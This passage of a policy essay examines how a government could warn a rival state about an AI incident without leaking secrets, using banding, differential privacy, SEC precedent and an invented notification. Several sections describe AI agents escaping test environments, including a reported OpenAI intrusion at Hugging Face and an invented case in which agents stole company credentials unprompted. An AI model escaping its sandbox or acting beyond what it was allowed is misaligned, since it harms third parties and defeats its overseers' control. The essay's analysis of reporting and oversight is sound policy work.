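The model's ability is a harder case because it affects how the administrator should respond. A very skilled intruder may have hidden something that a quick search would miss, so she should rebuild the machine instead of deleting a few suspicious files. The message can tell her to do that without describing the model's ability. Replacing a fact about the reporter with an instruction for the recipient is often the easiest way to cut leakage. But a careful reader may guess the fact from the instruction, and people take instructions less seriously when nobody gives them a reason.

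### Regulators and spies ask similar questions

A domestic regulator needs far more information than a foreign recipient does. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an article from the Institute for Law and AI, lists a dozen questions that a good report on the Hugging Face intrusion should answer, the first four of which come from the AI researcher Stephen Casper. The table gives a shortened version of each question, what a rival's analyst would learn from the answer, and what a foreign recipient could do with it.

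| Question | What an analyst would learn about | Recipient's task it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| How hard was it to escape the test environment? | Capability, weaknesses | None |
| What did the prompts and incentives push the models to do? | Capability | Telling an accident from an attack |
| How did the models differ from public ones? | Capability | None |
| How hard was it to stop the incident? | Response speed | Protection, in part |
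| How did the developer detect it, and how quickly? | Monitoring, response speed | None |
| How did the developer contain it, and how quickly? | Monitoring, response speed | Protection, in part |
| Had anything similar happened before? | Monitoring, weaknesses | Recognising earlier cases |
| How soon did the developer tell those affected? | Response speed | None |
| Was the test environment secure enough? | Weaknesses | None |
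| When will testing resume, and with what safeguards? | Weaknesses, pace of research | Knowing whether the danger continues |
| Is any of the harm still going on? | Little | Knowing whether the danger continues |
| What is still uncertain about the models and their security? | Capability, weaknesses | None |

By this rough count, an intelligence analyst would also ask eleven of the twelve questions. Only six of the twelve help a foreign recipient, and the answers to five of those six leak sensitive information. The sixth is whether any harm is still going on, which the recipient urgently needs to know and which reveals little else.

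None of the twelve questions covers server addresses or other traces that a defender could search for, so a developer could answer them all without giving an administrator in Shanghai anything to look for. The omission is reasonable because Arnold and Llerena are writing about oversight, and they do want governments to tell other companies about software flaws that might affect them.

American state laws require much less. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four items for a Californian incident report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) lists the same four. The main difference is the deadline, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in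 New York, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Even these short reports might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. As Arnold and Llerena explain, California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which would be hard to show in this case.

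The four-item form would make a poor notification, because an administrator could not use it to defend anything. Even a short report can leak a lot if it keeps the wrong fields, and this form's item on internal use is close to the model-status field that multiplied the rival's odds by nine in the earlier record of a review.

### Bands and rounded times

A band replaces an exact figure with a range, such as "10 to 100 systems". The recipient can still tell a minor event from a large one, but the rival can infer less. In the earlier example, the rival could combine a count of 600 agents with a later figure of 5% to work out that the laboratory ran 12,000. If the first message had given a band of "100 to 1,000 agents", the rival could have ruled out only the largest of the four possible totals, gaining 0.42 bits instead of two.

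The two governments have to fix the bands in advance. A drafter who picks a new range each time will tend to centre it on the true figure, and the recipient can narrow the figure down by comparing overlapping ranges. If one message gives "10 to 100" and the next gives "50 to 500" for the same systems, the number is between 50 and 100. A recipient who has only a band may prepare for the wrong scale, since cleaning 90 machines takes many more people than cleaning 12.

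Times need more care, because the recipient has to know which days of its own records to search. The safe way to round is to make the start earlier and the end later. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet just after midnight on 8 July. If a notification had given the start as "the week of 6 July", a defender would have searched two extra days of records but missed nothing. With "mid-July" as the start, she would have searched the wrong records.

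Rounding the times in a report to a rival protects little if the victims are in the rival's own country. Their logs show when the agents arrived and left, so the rival can recover the exact times.

### Leaving fields out or sending them later

The recipient rarely needs to know how someone noticed the incident, so the drafter should always leave that field out. If a government fills it in only when its developers' monitoring worked, a rival will soon learn that a missing field means an outsider complained first.

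If a report omits how an incident was detected, the recipient has less help catching similar incidents in its own laboratories. Advice on what to look for can make up for some of that loss. For example, if a monitor picked up a burst of unusual permission requests, the report can advise the recipient to search for such bursts without mentioning the monitor.

Other fields can be published later if they contain facts that will soon lose their value to a rival, such as the existence of a model that is about to go on sale or the name of a product whose maker is about to fix a flaw. Delay does little to protect lasting facts, such as an organisation's habits.

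Some proposals for domestic reporting split it into stages. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice when a full report would interfere with stopping the incident, then giving the details once it is over or when officials ask. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed SAFE, a scheme for incidents involving AI agents. According to the Internet Info Agency (2026), members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and file a confidential report within four business days. Where appropriate, a factual report would follow within 30 days and an update on repairs within 90.

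Staging also makes the first message more accurate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that if deadlines assume the analysis is finished, reports will be premature and unreliable. A shorter first message would have avoided errors like OpenAI's loose phrase "pre-release model".

The drawback is that the recipient has to act on incomplete information. Promising a second message also gives the rival something to ask about, and if that message never comes, the rival will wonder why.

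### A standard form

A blank field is informative when officials fill it in for some incidents and not others. Suppose they leave the model's name blank in 90% of incidents with internal-only models and 30% of incidents with public ones. A blank is then three times as likely if the model is internal-only, so a rival that initially put the chance of an internal-only model at 50% will raise it to 75%. If officials always leave the field blank, the rival's estimate stays at 50%.

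A form that both governments agree on before any emergency can make such a rule routine. It can also limit what each answer reveals by offering fixed choices instead of free text. Microsoft similarly replaced demonstration code with general descriptions for some of its partners.

To be consistent, the drafter has to withhold the name of a public model even when publishing it would be harmless. The form therefore needs an exception for incidents in which the model's users must do something, such as install an update. For every incident, it can include the question "Do users of any publicly available model need to act?" Answering "no" leaks a little, because that is always the answer for internal-only models and only sometimes the answer for public ones, but it leaks much less than the name would.

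Negotiators would have to agree on the form in advance, and the two sides may want different fields. The form also can't anticipate every incident, so drafters will need a free-text box for unusual ones, and most of the leakage will probably occur there.

### Pooled statistics and differential privacy

Some useful information isn't urgent. A government that wants to know whether agents are escaping from tests more often than last year could learn it from a yearly count, without details of any single case. California will publish a similar report. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents (text of the law on Counsel Stack). CalMatters (2025) notes the drawback that readers won't learn which models pose the threat. The names may come out anyway, because few developers are large enough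 to have such incidents and journalists will already know about some of the incidents.

If two countries pool their incident figures, each can work out the other's. If the United States and China published a joint total of ten incidents, and China knew that four were its own, it could work out that the United States had six. At least three countries have to contribute to prevent this, and even with three, two could combine their figures to work out the third's.

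The mathematical version of this protection is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006. The publisher adds random noise to a statistic, so that the result would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. Let $D$ be the list of incidents and $D'$ the same list with one incident added or removed. A method satisfies differential privacy at level $\varepsilon$ if, for every set of possible results $S$,

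$$P(\text{result in } S \mid D) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{result in } S \mid D')$$

The published figure can multiply a rival's estimate of the odds that a particular incident happened by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, even if the rival knows about all the other incidents. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more protection but requires more noise. For a simple count, the usual method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of $1/\varepsilon$, which is symmetrical and peaks sharply at zero. The noise is then within about $3/\varepsilon$ of zero 95% of the time.

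| $\varepsilon$ | Largest change in the rival's odds | Published figure if the true count is 3 (95% range) | Published figure if the true count is 3,000 (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ×1.1 | −27 to 33 | 2,970 to 3,030 |
| 0.5 | ×1.6 | −3 to 9 | 2,994 to 3,006 |
| 1 | ×2.7 | 0 to 6 | 2,997 to 3,003 |

The amount of noise depends on $\varepsilon$, not on the size of the count. At the strongest privacy setting in the table, the noise changes a count of 3,000 by at most 1% in a typical year, but it has a 37% chance of turning a count of three into zero or a negative number. Even at the weakest setting, readers can't reliably tell a year with one incident from a year with five, and the rival's odds can nearly triple.

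Differential privacy adds random noise to published counts. It is the wrong tool for serious AI incidents, because the noise would distort counts as low as three or four too much. It could work for common events, such as accounts that a developer bans for attempted hacking, but its guarantee covers only one record at a time. If three incidents have a common cause, the published count can change a rival's odds that all three happened by a factor of up to $e^{3\varepsilon}$, which is about 20 when $\varepsilon$ is 1. Republishing the same count with fresh noise also weakens the protection, because a reader can average the noise away.

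### Two real limits on detail

In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, faced a similar choice about cyber incidents. Once a company decided that an incident would matter to investors, the SEC wanted it to disclose the incident within four business days. Companies objected that the detail required by the proposed rule would help attackers. One industry association warned that a disclosure could tip off intruders whom the intelligence agencies were still watching.

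In the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (2023), the SEC cut three fields from its proposal: the state of repairs, whether the incident was ongoing, and whether the intruder had compromised any data. It also added an instruction that a company need not give technical information about its response, its systems or their possible flaws "in such detail as would impede" its response or repairs. But the SEC refused to let companies delay disclosure until they had contained the incident. The Attorney General can delay a disclosure that would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

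The SEC could cut so much because it was writing rules for investors, who mainly want to know what an incident will cost. A foreign government has no use for the effect on profits, but it does need to know whether the incident is still going on, which is one of the fields the SEC removed. The instruction on technical detail would transfer better because it ties each omission to a specific harm. But the company itself decides which details would impede its response, and it may be tempted to include those that are only embarrassing.

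METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face intrusion handled cuts more openly. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information, but the investigators had the right to describe the terms of their work, and they put a statement at the top about what was missing. METR wrote that, apart from the gaps they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing "that was important to our conclusions".

The report marks its omissions fairly specifically. OpenAI withheld some context on how it had trained and used the prototype, some figures, and details of how often the agents' virtual computers reset themselves. The investigators added that the missing details about resets did not seem important for understanding the incident. OpenAI also allowed only thirty of the more than one hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some others in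 curly brackets. The usual reason for these limits was to protect intellectual property.

Readers of such a report know roughly what is missing and why, and someone who saw the missing material tells them that the conclusions still hold. METR (2025) had done the same for an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, after seeing the versions with and without cuts, and found the cuts justified on balance. However, METR admits that it depends on good relations with developers and that this affected some of its judgement calls about wording and cuts. Marking a cut can also leak information, because a rival that sees OpenAI hiding the details of its resets learns that they are worth hiding.

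Governments would struggle to copy this. Beijing has little reason to trust an American organisation's word about what an American notification left out, and it would be hard to find an expert whom both governments trusted with the full text. But a reporting government can at least say what it has left out. If it writes "We are withholding the product's name until its maker releases a fix", the recipient knows that the first warning is incomplete and that a second is coming.

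### A worked notification

The example below is invented, including the names. Late on Monday 8 March 2027, American officials write the following draft for Beijing.

> At 03:10 UTC on Saturday 6 March, agents running Heron, an unreleased model that Alder Labs was testing for hacking ability, escaped through an open flaw in Quillpack, the program that supplies their software. About 340 of the 8,000 agents in the test took part. They entered the systems of 23 shipping companies in six countries, two of them in China, and copied login credentials. Nobody had told the agents to attack these companies. A customer complained at 09:00 on Monday, and Alder stopped the test at 15:30. Programs that the agents left on the companies' booking servers still contact an outside server (address attached). Alder had no monitoring on this test and is now installing it.

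The reviewers go through it field by field.

| Field | Recipient's task it helps with | Main leakage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 6 March, 03:10 | Recognition | Start of the detection delay | Keep the date only |
| Alder Labs; Heron, unreleased | None | A new internal-only model | Leave out |
| A test of hacking ability | Accident or attack | Little, as such tests are well known | Keep as "security test" |
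| Open flaw in Quillpack | Protection, for other users | A flaw to exploit | Send with the fix |
| 340 of 8,000 agents | None | Scale | Leave out |
| 23 companies in six countries | Recognition | Scale, monitoring coverage | Use a band |
| Two Chinese companies | Protection | Little | Name them in the attachment |
| Customer's complaint, Monday 09:00 | None | Monitoring, detection delay | Leave out |
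| Test stopped at 15:30 | Continuing danger | Response speed | Keep "stopped" |
| Leftover programs and server address | Recognition, protection, continuing danger | Little | Keep in full |
| No monitoring, now installing it | None | Monitoring | Leave out |
| No instruction to attack | Accident or attack | Some, about the model's behaviour | Keep |

The review also shows that the draft leaves out what the Chinese companies should do, what the Americans don't know, and when they will write again. The final text is slightly longer than the draft.

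> This is a warning about an accident. On 6 March, AI agents in an American developer's security test escaped and entered the systems of between 10 and 100 shipping companies. Nobody told them to. Two of the companies are in China, and the attachment names them. The developer has stopped the agents, but programs they left on booking servers may still be running. These programs contact the server listed in the attachment. Please block that address, search records from 6 March onwards for connections to it, rebuild any machine that made one, and replace the login credentials stored on it. Users of publicly available AI models do not need to act. Laboratories that test AI agents should keep those tests off the internet until we write again. We are withholding one technical detail until a fix exists. We do not know whether the agents reached other companies. Our next message will come by 20:00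 UTC on 10 March.

To check the result, the drafters can give it to network administrators who have not seen the first version and ask what they would do. An administrator at one of the Chinese companies could find the leftover programs, cut them off and replace the stolen credentials. Officials in Beijing would know that the agents had stopped but their programs had not. They could also check the message against the two companies' logs. If it is true, the logs should show the agents' own activity ending and only the automatic connections continuing. Matching logs wouldn't prove the intrusion was an accident, but they would be a reason to keep talking before retaliating.

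The final text leaks much less about the model than the draft, which states outright that Heron is unreleased. From the final version, the rival learns only the answer that users of public models need not act. If that answer is certain to appear for an internal-only model and 60% likely to appear for a public one, a rival that put the chance that Heron is unreleased at 50% would raise it to about 63%.

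The timing is harder to hide because the Chinese companies' logs may show agents at work from Saturday until Monday afternoon. If they do, Beijing will know that nobody stopped the agents over the weekend, whichever version of the report it receives. But without the time of the complaint, it can't tell whether Alder's staff noticed on Saturday and hesitated for two days or noticed on Monday and acted within hours.

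Leaving out the product name makes the report less useful to the recipient. Chinese laboratories that use Quillpack can't check it for the flaw, and the advice to keep tests off the internet is a clumsy substitute. Some in Beijing might suspect that Washington had invented the flaw to slow them down. If Quillpack's maker took weeks to fix it, the officials would have to reconsider withholding the name.

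### The balloon bombs of 1945

The United States once withheld a warning about enemy bombs from the public. Between November 1944 and April 1945, the Japanese army launched about 9,300 hydrogen balloons that carried bombs across the Pacific on high-altitude winds. People in North America found or saw about 300 of them. In January 1945 the US Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention the balloons. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Balloon Bombs*, officials wanted to prevent panic and to keep Japan from learning whether the launches were succeeding.

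The censorship was very effective at preventing leakage. The Japanese army learned of only one landing, in Montana, which a Chinese newspaper reported in December, before the censors made their request. With little evidence that its balloons were arriving, the army launched the last one on 20 April. Paper and hydrogen were also running short, so it is hard to say how much the censorship shortened the campaign.

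On 5 May, Elsie Mitchell and five children from a Sunday school found a balloon in the woods near Bly, Oregon. Its bomb exploded and killed all six. Army investigators concluded that somebody had probably kicked or dropped the bomb, which had lain there for about a month. Japan had launched its last balloon fifteen days earlier, so American officials had little left to protect by staying silent, though they could not have been sure of that.

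The government lifted the blackout on 22 May to warn the public. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Japan's Rambling Balloon Barrage*, the War and Navy Departments had concluded that "the saving of even one American life" would outweigh anything Japan gained from learning that its balloons had landed. Officials told people, especially those west of the Mississippi, not to touch or approach unfamiliar objects.

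An earlier warning would have confirmed to Japan that some balloons were getting through, which was what its army most wanted to know. But the warning could have left out how many had landed, where, and what damage they had done. The group near Bly needed only a description of the balloons and advice to leave them alone.

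## Does leakage justify not notifying?

American officials kept quiet about the balloon bombs because Japan could have learned from a public warning. A government deciding whether to notify a rival of an AI incident can make the same case for silence. The argument has four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false.

1. The notification would tell the rival something new about the reporter.
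2. The rival could use what it learned.
3. The damage to the reporter would exceed the benefit of the warning.
4. No shorter notification would avoid the damage.

### Whether the rival learns anything new

A notification often reveals little about a released model or about an ability that public tests have already shown, as Epoch AI argued after the Hugging Face intrusion. If the victim is in the rival's country, investigators there also have the logs.

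A rival is most likely to learn something new from a notification when an internal-only model causes an incident that never spreads beyond the developer's systems. But the rival seldom needs a warning about such an incident, because nothing has reached its networks, so the reporter usually has the least reason to notify in the cases where notifying would reveal the most.

In some cases, though, the rival has no evidence of its own and still needs the warning. Criminals may have stolen a model but not yet used it, or a laboratory may have found a fault in a common training method that could affect the rival's models too.

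### Whether the rival can use it: the May case

A well-known story from the Second World War suggests how much damage one careless disclosure can do. In June 1943 Andrew Jackson May, who chaired the Military Affairs Committee of the US House of Representatives, held a press conference after touring the Pacific. He wanted to reassure families with sons in the submarine service, so he explained that American submarines were surviving because the Japanese set their depth charges (underwater bombs that explode at a chosen depth) too shallow. News agencies sent the story out the same day, and a newspaper in Honolulu printed it.

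Vice Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific submarines, believed that the Japanese then reset their depth charges to about 250 feet. *The Congressman Who Accidentally Told Japan How to Sink American Submarines* (2026) quotes him as saying after the war that the indiscretion "cost us ten submarines and 800 officers and men". The United States lost 52 submarines and more than 3,500 submariners in the war, so Lockwood blamed May for about a fifth of the losses.

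The evidence for this is weak. No document connects the press conference to the loss of any submarine. A post-war assessment by the Navy's Pacific submarine fleet confirmed that Japanese depth-charge settings got deeper after 1943, but did not find that May had caused the change. It also found that the Japanese never worked out how deep American submarines could go. In 1943 Japan introduced a new depth charge that sank about 50% faster and reached nearly 475 feet, and its designers had presumably started work before May spoke. *Japanese Anti-Submarine Warfare and Weapons*, from a US Navy study, reports that Japan was researching triggers for deeper explosions. Even the basic figures are uncertain. *The Congressman Who Accidentally Told Japan How to Sink American Submarines* gives the older charge a maximum setting of 200 feet in one place and implies almost 400 in another.

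The best-known submarine that people connect with May's remark is the USS *Wahoo*, which sank on 11 October 1943 with all 80 men aboard. A Japanese aircraft spotted it on the surface and attacked, then ships and planes followed its trail of leaking oil and dropped as many as 50 charges. The wreck lies at 213 feet, about as deep as the submarine could have gone there, so even a charge set to 200 feet would have exploded close to the seabed.

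The story is still plausible because May's information would have been unusually easy to use. It concerned a mistake in Japan's methods that Japan could correct by doing little more than changing a setting. A few facts in an AI incident notification, such as an unfixed flaw or the signal that revealed an intruder, are almost as easy to use.

It is much harder for a state to act on the knowledge that a rival has a better model, because catching up takes researchers, chips and time. Even a state that knows exactly what to do can fail to do it. American investigators found after the Second World War that the Japanese high command had considered almost every advanced form of anti-submarine warfare, but that there was an "enormous gulf" between its ideas and what it achieved.

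### When transparency is too dangerous

Arms control provides the strongest general argument that a state can lose too much by informing a rival. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states often refuse to let inspectors in because the inspectors would see too much. Inspections could remove the fear of cheating, which is the usual explanation for why states spend so much on weapons when an agreement to limit them would leave both sides better off.

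In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other monitors it. If the monitoring is too unlikely to catch a violation, the first state does better by cheating. But closer monitoring can expose military secrets, and beyond some point the monitoring state would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. An agreement can work only if some level of monitoring deters cheating without giving the monitoring state reason to abandon it.

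$$\tau_{\min} \le \tau \le \tau_{\max}$$

If monitoring revealed only whether the other state was complying, the two sides could always find a workable level of monitoring, however tempting it was to cheat. When it also reveals a lot about other things, $\tau_{\max}$ can fall below $\tau_{\min}$, and then no agreement is possible.

Iraq is their most striking example. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In the early 1930s, the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they might reveal that some stocks of war material had run dangerously low.

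Negotiators can sometimes solve this problem by designing checks that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

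The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their cases show that the problem arose in all of these races, but not that it caused all that spending.

### From inspections to voluntary notices

Coe and Vaynman count voluntary reporting as a form of monitoring, and warn that it "may enable unintended inferences about undisclosed information". But their argument applies less strongly to a notification whose sender chooses the contents. Monitoring has to reveal a lot because it must be good enough to catch a liar. A notification can reveal less. For example, a network administrator needs only a server's address to block it. The sender can also leave out details that would be dangerous to reveal.

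The minimum a government must disclose rises if the recipient doubts the warning. If Chinese officials suspect that what Washington calls an accident was an attack, they may ask for the agents' instructions and a full record of what the agents did, which would reveal far more than the original message. Penalties for failing to notify, which the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian has called for, would raise the minimum further. Enforcing them would require checking that neither government was hiding incidents, which would bring back inspections and their risks. Coe and Vaynman's argument therefore supports keeping the channel voluntary, but it is a fairly weak reason not to use it.

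Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, applies their work to AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026), which imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Even narrow reports could show a rival how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if the rival combined them with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. The rival could also keep the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Fear of this would lead each side to share less, which would make the other side more doubtful and lead it to demand more data, and those demands would increase the fear.

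Occasional accident reports would give a rival much less material than a steady record of training runs, although the rival could store them just as easily. Daley's point about incentives probably matters more. He thinks exchanging warnings is attractive if neither state expects a small lead to become permanent. A state that expects its lead to be decisive would want to keep the advantage of surprise and would have the best reason to stay silent about an incident that revealed how far ahead it was.

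### When revealing a capability helps the reporter

A state sometimes wants its rival to know what it can do, because a secret weapon can't deter anyone, so leakage isn't always a loss. Green and Long (2017) suggest in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that before a government reveals a secret capability, it should consider how unique the capability is and how easily the adversary could counter it.

During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. When a spy ring gave the secret away, the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. By contrast, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, because the intercepts showed that Moscow was lying about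 the incident. The ability to listen in was useful but hardly unique, and changing the communications would have been difficult for a slow-moving Soviet bureaucracy.

In their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long find a similar pattern in long peacetime competitions. Governments are more likely to reveal a capability if they might be able to duplicate it and doubt that the adversary can respond. In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) reviews that article and adds that a government can reveal what a weapon does while hiding the technical data, so it does not have to choose between full secrecy and full disclosure.

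The same two considerations give different answers for different facts in a notification.

| Fact about the reporter | Could it replace the capability? | Could the rival counter it cheaply? | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer has a strong internal-only model | Usually, with its next model | No | Reveal if useful |
| Staff respond to alerts within an hour, even at night | Yes | No | Reveal if useful |
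| One particular signal gave the agents away | Sometimes | Yes, by avoiding the signal | Conceal |
| A secret AI tool can disable the rival's missiles | Often not | Yes, by repairing the weakness | Conceal |

However, an accident is a poor way to show off a model, because it also shows that the developer lost control of it. A government that wants to impress a rival also doesn't need an incident channel. Washington, for example, could encourage a developer to publish its test results. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state will reveal any information that helps it, whether or not an agreement requires it to.

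Reassuring a rival is a better reason to notify than boasting about a model's abilities, which gives the rival no evidence that the event was an accident. A government that promptly admits an embarrassing accident gives its rival some reason to believe that it really was one, particularly if the rival can check part of the account against its own logs.

### Whether evidence of a lead invites sabotage

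Revealing strength can also provoke a rival. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. The sabotage might start with cyberattacks and extend to missile strikes.

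AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't see each other's progress clearly enough for deterrence through threats of sabotage to be safe. American analysts might notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was actually preparing a national cloud computing service. They might also miss a real breakthrough in algorithms, which leaves fewer visible traces than a data centre. Each state would have a reason to understate its progress to avoid sabotage. On this view, a government with a real lead should be very reluctant to send a notification describing an unusually capable model.

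The worry seems overstated for most incidents. A break-in shows that a model is good at hacking, which is far short of surpassing humans at nearly everything. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had a model stronger than its products, and no sabotage became public afterward, though successful sabotage might well stay secret. A notification would be more dangerous if it revealed that an AI system had greatly sped up its own development, because a rival might then think it had only weeks to act.

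Silence has a similar risk. American officials took Iraq's refusal to admit inspectors as evidence that it was hiding weapons. If China found traces of an American AI agent that the United States had never mentioned, it could likewise conclude that the United States was hiding something much more important than an accident.

### Weighing the damage against the warning

Even a government that cares only about its own interests can gain from warning a rival. According to Lawfare, an "AI hotline" could help prevent unintended escalation. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington depended on a runner to carry their messages to the telegraph office. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline the following year.

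Let $q$ be the chance that the rival finds the incident by itself, $m$ the chance that it then mistakes the incident for an attack, and $M$ the damage to the reporter if it does. Let $D$ be the damage from leakage. If a notification would prevent the mistake and has no other benefit, staying silent is better only when

$$D > q\,m\,M$$

Suppose that if the rival finds the incident, there is a 5% chance of a mistake that would do the reporter 1,000 units of damage. Suppose also that leakage from a full notification would do 10 units of damage, and leakage from a short one would do 0.5.

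| Incident | Chance the rival finds it | Value of the warning | Full notification | Short notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents entered the rival's networks | 50% | 25 units | Worth sending | Worth sending |
| Agents stayed inside the developer's systems | 2% | 1 unit | Not worth sending | Worth sending |

These numbers are invented, and officials could easily disagree about $m$ by a factor of ten, but the result for agents in the rival's networks is fairly robust. If a notification only halved the chance of a mistake, it would still be worth 12.5 units, more than the damage from the full version. The calculation also leaves out two things that make notifying more attractive, the lives and property that a warning might save in the rival's country and the chance that the rival will send warnings in return.

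The case for not notifying a rival is strongest when the incident left no outside traces and the rival doesn't need to respond. Much then depends on whether a shorter message is possible, as the second row of the table shows.

### When no shorter notification would work

Whoever drafts a notification can usually cut the most revealing facts and keep the useful ones, as in the invented Heron example. This doesn't work when the recipient needs the same fact that the state wants to keep secret.

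Green and Long describe a possible historical model for such a case. According to East German intelligence sources, in the early 1980s the United States developed an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The Soviets could apparently have fixed the weaknesses it relied on fairly easily if they had known about them. Suppose a modern government built an AI agent for the same purpose and the agent escaped into the rival's command network during a test. A useful warning would have to identify the machines to check, which would point the rival to the weakness. The government would also be admitting that it had been preparing to attack those machines.

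All the premises about leakage hold in this case. The information is new, the rival can use it immediately, and cutting the message down would make it useless. But an unexplained fault in a nuclear command network is also the incident a rival would be most likely to mistake for the start of a war, so $M$ is enormous. Silence would be reckless unless the government was confident it could remove the agent before anyone noticed.

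Silence is better justified when an agent from a secret intelligence project strays into a foreign company's network. Even a brief notification could expose the project, and a misunderstanding would do much less harm. The government might still be able to protect the company by asking the maker of the affected software to release a fix. In other cases, silence may be justified for only a few days, until someone has repaired a flaw or shut down a server.

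### Positions on the US-China channel

Several commentators think the US and China could start safely with limited exchanges. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Kyle Chan suggests nonbinding safety guidelines and sharing limited information about attempted misuse. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* quotes him proposing a broader exchange that includes "safety incidents". Starting with misuse would be safer, because accident reports reveal more about the reporting country's own developers.

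Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes regular meetings between technical experts, without bargaining over concessions. Experts who know each other would probably be less likely to misread a warning, though they would also learn more from it.

Supporters of this approach think the two governments can cooperate without trusting each other. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), written from Tsinghua University, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026) says that mutual interest, not trust, has sustained Brookings' unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua. That is encouraging, but unofficial policy discussions don't require anyone to hand over details of a recent accident.

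Others think distrust should limit what the United States agrees to. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington to talk but not to sign anything. It argues that outsiders can't distinguish an AI research programme that obeys a treaty from one that breaks it, and that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. Coe and Vaynman's history supports the comparison, since the great powers managed between the world wars to limit large warships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft or land forces. However, this is an objection to limits on AI, which a voluntary notification doesn't impose.

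Critics cited in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* say that Beijing has a long history of dissembling and will use talks as a cover for complaints about export controls. ChinaFile concedes that they may be right, but points out that China has since become more attentive to AI risks. Dishonesty does affect notifications, because a dishonest partner could send empty warnings while receiving real ones. If the channel is voluntary, the other side could respond by sending less.

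Distrust can also make a warning less useful, because the warning may arrive when nobody is willing to answer. Karson and Koh write that China cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, which made the line between the US and Chinese defence ministries effectively unusable.

Other commentators, including LaRoche (cited by EconoTimes), are more concerned about the lack of criteria for notifying. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that the two countries also lack the institutions to write them. Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI risks, and the American evaluation process is voluntary, contested and incomplete. The paper estimates that the work will take at least one to two years. Karson and Koh would rather not wait for domestic reporting systems to mature,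 and suggest basing a shared template on existing frameworks, such as the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents.

Without an agreed list of reportable incidents, officials are more likely to stay silent. They have to judge all four premises during an emergency, when they know least about what happened. The people who guard the secrets will easily see the possible harm from leakage, while the benefit of a warning is to prevent a misunderstanding that may never occur. Officials can weigh the harm and benefit more evenly if they decide in advance which incidents to report and in what form.
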